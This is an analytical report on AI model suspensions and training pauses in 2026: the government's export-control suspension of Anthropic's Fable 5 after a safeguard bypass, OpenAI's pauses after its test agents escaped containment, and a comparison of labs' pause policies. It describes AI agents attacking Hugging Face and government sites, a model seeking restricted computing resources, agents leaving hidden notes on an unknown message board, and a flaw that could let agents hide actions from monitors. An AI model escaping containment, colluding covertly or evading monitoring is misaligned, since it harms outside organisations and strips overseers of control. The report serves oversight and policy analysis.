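Accounts of the next day conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials said they had tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before officials gave it 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump,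 alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused.

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

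Export law was a poor fit for the problem because it distinguishes people by nationality, whereas a way around a model's safeguards works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 even after a Canadian nurse lost access.

The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. S&P Global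 (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to block.

### Anthropic's objections

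Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company wrote that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the letter did mention a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. That explains why the department thought it had the power to act, but an engineer couldn't have learned from it what to repair.

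Anthropic also thought the response was out of proportion. It argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that recalling every model with a comparable weakness would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Some of them worried about the suspension because defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did.

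Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". California's rules for robotaxis come closer to such a process, since a company can get a hearing within weeks of an immediate suspension.

### How the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get around. Many security experts think no developer can build these at present, so that condition would have kept Fable 5 suspended indefinitely, but the government eventually accepted much less.

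On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. If officials mainly worried about who was using the models, it was reasonable to bring Mythos 5 back first for organisations they had approved, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

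By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique Amazon found in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which made the restored product slightly less useful for some users.

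The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This was a better check than OpenAI or xAI arranged for the chatbots they repaired in 2025, since CAISI earns nothing from Fable 5. But Anthropic gave no figures from the test. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the result supports Anthropic's claim that the suspension was unnecessary at least as much as it supports the claim that the repair helped.

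Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific:

- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
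- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and share its fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The second promise most directly addresses what went wrong in June. The others mostly concern future models, and early access may not have prevented this dispute, because Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

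The company has also begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The rating would depend on how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. The scale could give governments a threshold for stopping a model, something they lacked in June. But they should be careful about adopting the companies' threshold, because several of the companies drafting the scale sell models it would apply to.

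### A security risk or political leverage?

The government says it found a security risk and lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with it. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which retells a Politico report. Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk. The new classifier is also a real change aimed at the weakness that led to the order.

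Officials had other security worries. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model that spring, and Anthropic added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Albergotti reports that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the order, but Anthropic says officials did not mention it in talks about Fable. If such access was a major reason, the approved list for Mythos 5 addressed it but the classifier did not.

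The less flattering account is that the government used the export controls to make a company it disliked more cooperative. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the earlier dispute.

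Some of what officials told reporters fits this account better than the security one. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models fully secure, the solution might be an "attitude fix". Lutnick addressed the final letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, whom officials had criticised. Anthropic also found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results that had alarmed the government when they came from Fable 5, but the June order did not cover those models.

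The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners when it launched on 26 June. The government cleared a wider release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Officials seem to have been alarmed about hacking. Bad relations probably made the order more abrupt, and the talks then had to address both the weakness and the government's relationship with Anthropic.

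The controls may also have become less useful. Asokan (2026) notes in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* that the reversal followed a report that a new Chinese model, which anyone could download, was as capable as Mythos. If officials believed the report, they had less reason to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners, regardless of what Anthropic had fixed.

Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough for the government to lift the suspension. If it would have been, Fable 5 returned largely because Anthropic repaired it. If the government also insisted on promises about future releases, it kept Fable 5 suspended partly for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

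### The right to reimpose the controls

Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The full terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret.

A regulator needs a way to stop a system again if the repair fails, and Italy and Indonesia kept similar powers. The powers differ in what would trigger them. The Garante warned that it would intervene if OpenAI carried out the published measures badly, though it also left room for further action when its investigation ended. OpenAI therefore had a fairly clear idea of how to avoid a second ban. The word "circumstances" could cover a new hacking technique, but also a new dispute with the White House.

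This vagueness could make Anthropic less open. The company has promised to report serious ways around its safeguards, but any such report might give the government a reason to restrict its best model again. Anthropic therefore has an incentive to decide that borderline cases aren't serious enough to report. A published threshold would weaken that incentive, because Anthropic would know which findings it could report without risking another shutdown.

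The June order also affects developers that have never received such an order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the result is effectively a licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June said it created no mandatory licensing. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review.

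Fortune (2026) reported that in August the administration completed a voluntary framework for vetting models before release but had no plans to publish it. Government testers may well check Fable 5's safeguards again under Anthropic's promises. Neither the testers nor Anthropic has committed to publishing the results, so customers might not hear of a failed test unless the government suspended the model again.

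## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models several times in 2026 without a government order. It stopped some training, testing and internal use, but customers kept access to ChatGPT throughout. The company set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

In July and September, models that OpenAI was testing reached external systems that the company had meant to keep off limits. The July incident included an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before that incident, OpenAI had suspended and then restored its employees' access to one model. In August, it found that Astra, a model in development, might be dangerously good at hacking.

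| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | When the public learned it had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a long-running model | Not disclosed | Several weeks before 20 July | 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Late July | Two weeks later | 18 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Piece by piece | 18 August, for the first pieces |
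| The largest planned training run | By 18 August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training and testing of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 23 October |

### The long-running model

In May OpenAI announced that an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of employees began using the model, it took actions that nobody had approved and that OpenAI's tests had not predicted, so the company suspended access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the repair.

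OpenAI identified several causes. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. Its models also remembered their instructions less well during long tasks. The existing safeguards judged each action separately, so they could miss a series of harmless-looking actions that had a harmful result. OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions, wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

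OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though the company gave no figures. It rated every action they missed as low in severity. An outsider might have given a higher rating to one of these, in which the model tried without good reason to access computing resources that other employees were using. OpenAI also noted that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

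By the five-part test, this return was partly justified. The company had found causes, designed remedies for them, and brought the model back to a limited group under monitoring. But it published little evidence that the remedies worked and named no outsider who had checked them.

OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access returned. On the same day, it discovered that its agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) were attacking Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The discovery did not contradict the statement, which was about employees' use of one model, because the agents were part of a test. However, OpenAI was not yet monitoring all of its tests and training runs, so it could easily have missed incidents elsewhere.

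### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed each training run and test and decided whether it could safely resume. Some needed only the new controls, while others needed further changes.

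The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had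 previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of such a risk.

On 18 August the company explained its new rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- Workloads that run untrusted code need stronger isolation from everything else.
- A single failure must not be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.
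- OpenAI tests these barriers continuously and is investing in using its own models to do so.
- Automatic monitoring covers all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of tools.

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Under the new system, small detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

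This 30-minute rule is a good example of the fifth part of the test, a stated trigger for stopping again. Neither Uber's test programme nor the natalizumab monitoring programme had a trigger as specific. OpenAI also staged the return properly. It cleared workloads one at a time, moved safety research to the new systems first and still had many Astra workloads on hold on 18 August.

The other parts were weaker. Forlini points out that the company had not yet published a full technical account of the attack, so outsiders could not tell whether the new rules dealt with its cause. The company had published one by 26 August. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". General security improvements are worth having, but they do not necessarily fix what failed. The company also said it had tested its defences by attacking them, but it gave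 no results, and it had not yet carried out its plans to involve outside organisations.

OpenAI also restarted training before it knew how large the problem was. Kahn reports that over the following weeks the company acknowledged dozens more incidents from before 20 July, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If several of these incidents had different causes, a remedy based on the first incident might not have addressed them all.

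### The run that stayed on hold

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run did not resume with the others. The company wrote on 18 August that it would first train and test at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It did not specify a figure or test result that would allow the run to go ahead.

It is unclear whether the run put on hold in August ever went ahead. Reuters' report of the October restart refers to the most advanced models in general and doesn't mention that run. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, states that OpenAI would abandon the run involved in the September incident and start a new one, but doesn't identify the abandoned run as the one put on hold in August. OpenAI may have started the August run without announcing it, merged it into a later one or dropped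 it.

Testing at small scale before a large run is sensible, and this appeared to be the most cautious of the summer's measures, but it is also the hardest to verify. The run had not begun, and companies postpone planned projects for many reasons, including a shortage of computing power. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI held the run back for safety or it was late for some other reason, or notice when the hold ends.

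### The incident of 20 September

The next incident came 33 days after OpenAI announced the new rules. It was a recurrence in the most important respect, because a model under test had again got past the limits on its internet access, but it was much less serious. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was still the worst event the company had seen.

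Some of the August measures worked, and detection became much faster. Forlini reports that before the July attack, agents had worked together for months and left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. In September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

However, Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system failed and that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier. Nobody seems to have discovered before September that the shutdown system might fail.

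The incident also raised doubts about training as a safeguard. 北京商报 reports that the model behaved this way even though its training had penalised such behaviour. OpenAI decided to discard the run and start again with more training against it. This was more thorough than closing the gap and continuing the run, since a model that has learned to get around restrictions may find another gap. Scatter Lab had made a similar choice when it destroyed the first Lee Luda instead of patching it.

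### What OpenAI required of itself

OpenAI disclosed the September incident and the new pause on 25 September, five days after the incident. This time it stated a restart condition in advance. According to the technical report that Kahn quotes, training would stay paused until the company had "validated that the gap is resolved" and "performed additional red-teaming" (test attacks on its own system).

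The first half of this condition requires a result that engineers can check by repeating what the model did. The second half requires only more red-teaming, so OpenAI could have found ten serious flaws, left them unfixed and still met it. A stronger condition would have required red-teamers to find no serious flaws in a final round.

OpenAI also described the condition in looser terms. Condon quotes a company statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Kahn quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the models would stay off until the company had "hardened our systems further". Neither version is specific enough for an outsider to determine that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

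OpenAI did better than its wording required. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, and OpenAI fixed them in its own systems, Reuters reports. The company also barred internet access during the training of frontier models. The restart on 1 October covered reinforcement learning and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

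The discovery of new flaws is evidence that the exercise was serious, but also that the August defences had several holes, of which the September model had found one. The exercise is more reassuring if the agents kept attacking after the last fix and found nothing, because the remedy would then have passed a hard test. If the company instead fixed the flaws they had found and restarted without testing again, there may have been more to find. It isn't clear from Reuters' account which happened.

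The two restarts compare as follows:

| Part of the test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | Probably, but not yet published at the time of the announcement | Yes, a specific gap in network restrictions |
| Remedy acts on the cause | Broad hardening | Gap blocked at two levels, internet access barred, run discarded |
| Evidence that it works | Red-teaming, no results published | Attacks by AI agents, which found new flaws |
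| Independent check | None known | None known before the restart |
| Staged, with a trigger | Yes, by workload, with a 30-minute rule that later failed | Tighter limits, but no stages announced |

The October return was better justified than the August one because OpenAI knew what had gone wrong and tested its fix more rigorously. In both cases, OpenAI alone decided that the work was done.

### Three weeks before the public knew

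OpenAI announced the October restart 22 days after training resumed. Until then, anyone following the news would have thought that the company's strongest models were still off, and so could not have questioned the decision. On Schelling's argument, a quiet restart like this does a company's reputation little harm.

The delay may have had a practical reason. OpenAI disclosed the flaw in the compression tool on the same day as the restart, and security researchers usually keep such flaws private until a fix is available. But the company could have announced the restart on 1 October without mentioning the flaw.

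Because of the delay, OpenAI could also announce a restart that had apparently gone well for three weeks, but this was weak evidence of safety. The September incident came roughly six weeks after training had resumed in August. If such incidents still happened at random about once every six weeks, there would be about a 60 percent chance of having none in the first 22 days.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

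Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed stricter requirements for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the system, and the investigation of incidents.

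A safety case would improve on the September condition because its author has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. More red-teaming would be one piece of that evidence, and a reader could ask who attacked the system, for how long and what they found. A safety case would also cover flaws that have not yet caused an incident, whereas a restart condition written after an accident tends to focus on that accident.

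But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. It warned that making them as rigorous as in older industries would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability. An aircraft maker can draw on decades of data about how metal fatigues, whereas an AI developer arguing that its model is safe has to rely partly on tests of earlier, weaker models. Reuters' report of the restart doesn't mention a safety case, so it's unclear whether the run that began in October had one.

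On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more settled system. It introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's strongest models now test the containment continually, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This ability to stop output directly addresses the two and a half hours in September, if someone tests it regularly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that monitoring now covers every internal use of models with tools, and that OpenAI accepts that isolated environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

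If OpenAI keeps to these reviews, restarting a model after an incident could become part of an ordinary procedure, like an application to the FDA, and depend less on how impatient managers are. The reviews would still not be an independent check, because the reviewers work for OpenAI.

### What outsiders could see

On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced the restart, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of the company's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities. According to Reuters, one could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

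This is worrying because OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring, which was the first of the three safeguards in the August plan and the one that worked best in September. An agent that can hide its actions could also make a quiet period look safer than it was, since the company would count only what it had detected.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its "production safeguards", but they had not verified this. They had carried out the review earlier in the year, so it was not a check on the October restart. The review still shows that outsiders with access can find faults that the company's own staff have missed. A second visit to test the patches would have been an easy way to supply the independent check that both returns lacked.

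Transluce, an independent AI research organisation without access to OpenAI's internal systems, reported signs that OpenAI agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to get into a US Department of Education website during the summer. OpenAI had confirmed neither report by 26 September. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. People outside a company can sometimes spot suspicious activity on the internet, but they struggle to prove whose model was responsible and can't see what happened inside the company's systems.

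An outside observer therefore could not confirm even that a pause was in force. People can see grounded planes at an airport, but a data centre looks the same whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's account may well be accurate, since it disclosed several embarrassing incidents that nobody else had reported, but almost all the evidence for its dates comes from the company itself.

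### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the delay to new models, which probably cost more.

The pauses were still cheap compared with taking a product off the market, because ChatGPT continued to earn money. California's restriction on Waymo similarly left the company with most of its income. A developer can afford to suspend training for longer than it could afford to switch off its chatbot. But it loses ground to competitors in building the next model, which its investors may care about more than lost income.

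Monitoring uses computing power every day, including the many days on which the monitors find nothing. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models being monitored. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller. If monitored work made up half of the total, for instance, monitoring would add about 10 percent. The pressure to cut back will probably grow as the July attack recedes into the past. In its July post, OpenAI was already adjusting the monitor on its long-running model to interrupt users less often, though it intended to do this without weakening the protection.

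Rivals add to the pressure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that developers and countries needed tools for coordinating this kind of slowdown. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Axios notes that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause in February. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded to three escapes during outside tests of its models by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing the set-up of some training environments and pausing non-essential training. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it presumably let Anthropic's most important runs continue.

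By December OpenAI was arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common thresholds. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't define the first threshold or how to pass it. Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but vague ones would leave each company to judge itself, much as OpenAI did in October.

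### A working process with no outside judge

There is a good case that the pauses show a safety process working. OpenAI voluntarily stopped work it badly wanted to continue, and stopped again when its first fix proved inadequate. It detected the September incident within minutes, published it within a week and discarded the training run. It also said it expects to "hit pause" again as models develop. The company argues that no set of tests can predict everything a new model will do, so it has to start with limited use, watch closely and stop when something goes wrong. By that standard, a careful developer would pause briefly several times, and one that never paused would be more worrying.

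Critics can reply that OpenAI caused the incident, set the condition for restarting, judged for itself whether it had met that condition, and told the public afterwards. It resumed training in August before it had traced the other incidents, and its defences failed within about six weeks. This fits the incentive models, in which even a sincere firm restarts too early. OpenAI's engineers may honestly have believed in August that the barriers were strong enough, but they also had strong reasons to want that to be true.

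The criticism that the pauses were too short is less convincing by itself. Eleven days in September may have been plenty to close one known gap and have AI agents attack the fix. The two-week pause in the summer looks too short in hindsight, but a longer one would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to look for what it had missed. In September, the agents found new flaws in less than two weeks. If OpenAI had run an equally thorough test before the August restart, it might have found the September gap and noticed that the automatic shutdown didn't work. A few days of testing by METR or Redwood Research at that point might have done more good than extending the pause by a month and relying on OpenAI's own tests.

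## What frontier developers have promised about pausing

OpenAI worked out most of the terms of its 2026 pauses after something had gone wrong, even though it already had a published policy on when it would stop developing or releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had such policies too. This kind of commitment lets a company decide how cautious to be before it has a valuable model waiting. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their commitments more dependent on what rivals do, and none of the three companies has named a test that a paused model would have to pass.

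### Three policies side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the Google DeepMind column below follows the company's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025. Each policy lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or speeding up AI research.

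| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals have strong safeguards | A model that reaches the "High" level (no release) or "Critical" level (no further development) without adequate safeguards | A model that reaches a critical capability level when existing safeguards may not be enough, though a pause is optional |
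| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal councils |
| What permits a restart | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, or safeguards as good as rivals' | Safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk | Safeguards that the councils consider adequate |
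| Who outside checks | A reviewer in some cases, without a veto | Outside testers if OpenAI chooses | Outside testers if Google chooses |
| What lets the company out | Losing its lead, or a change of policy by the board | A rival's release of a risky system without comparable safeguards | Other developers' failure to adopt similar rules |

Anthropic has promised to delay only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must delay such a model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when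 it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The two rules don't cover the case in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the rules don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. Several developers release models of similar ability, so having a careless rival close behind is probably the usual situation.

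Anthropic has the most developed arrangement for outside review. It must find a reviewer with no financial interest in the company if its risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, approves the reviewer and can request a review itself. The reviewer may publish disagreements, but normally receives the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so the criticism may come after the decision.

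OpenAI's rule is simpler and doesn't depend on who is ahead. Its weakness is at the Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, notes that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached that level in hacking, it had days to write the stricter rules and decide which work met them.

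Google DeepMind makes the weakest commitment. Under its framework, the company's response to a dangerous model may include putting development on hold, which it could do without a framework.

When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, the applicant gets a list of deficiencies and a date for the agency's answer. None of the three policies provides anything similar. Outside critics would also struggle to use a phrase such as "strong argument" to challenge a company that restarts too early, because the company can always present an argument and call it strong.

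### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a firmer rule on pausing. The policy grouped safeguards into levels and required stronger ones as models became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company had committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the sentence PC Gamer quotes, the pause applied "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the necessary safety procedures.

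Anthropic's promise was always somewhat conditional. The company could revise the policy at any time, and the October 2024 version noted that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards. But many people, including some of the company's supporters, had come to think of the policy as a promise to stop regardless of what anyone else did.

The company also relaxed some details of its policy when they became inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) recounts in its history of the policy that in 2024 it disclosed finishing a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and changed the interval to six months. It said that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that needed a certain level of security, it removed some insiders from the list of attackers that level had to withstand. It argued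 that these insiders did not matter much for the risks in question. Both explanations are reasonable, but both changes also made compliance easier at about the time it had become difficult.

The main change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the stricter safeguards into the second group. The company wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed weak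 regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic concedes in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to sacrifice anything to keep it. This could count as honesty, since other companies and regulators are better off knowing in advance that a developer will not pause alone. It also fits Kydland and Prescott's account of why promises fail. By 2026 the commitment had already brought Anthropic trust and recruits, but the sacrifices needed to keep it were still to come.

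Critics mostly took the second view. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. In November 2026, days before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision. They also objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it.

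Later revisions changed less, though one concerns the trigger for the commitment to delay. In February a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In July Anthropic specified that a model does not meet this test if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. This is defensible because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But a model could do much of Anthropic's research without triggering the commitment, provided it could not replace the whole staff. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

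### A delay that the policy did not require

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that pre-training, the first stage of building a model, had moved from November to January. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values). According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

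Accounts differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that pauses only releases can still train stronger models and use them internally. If it delays only pre-training, it can still release models it has already built.

The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it can still pause without a binding promise. Anthropic paused alone while its competitors carried on, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had just gone public, but investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

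Anthropic also kept full control over the restart. Nolan reports that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version was still current, so the company had not written the delay into its policy. It may do so soon, because it plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

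### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. With such clauses, the least careful developer could give every other company an excuse to relax its requirements.

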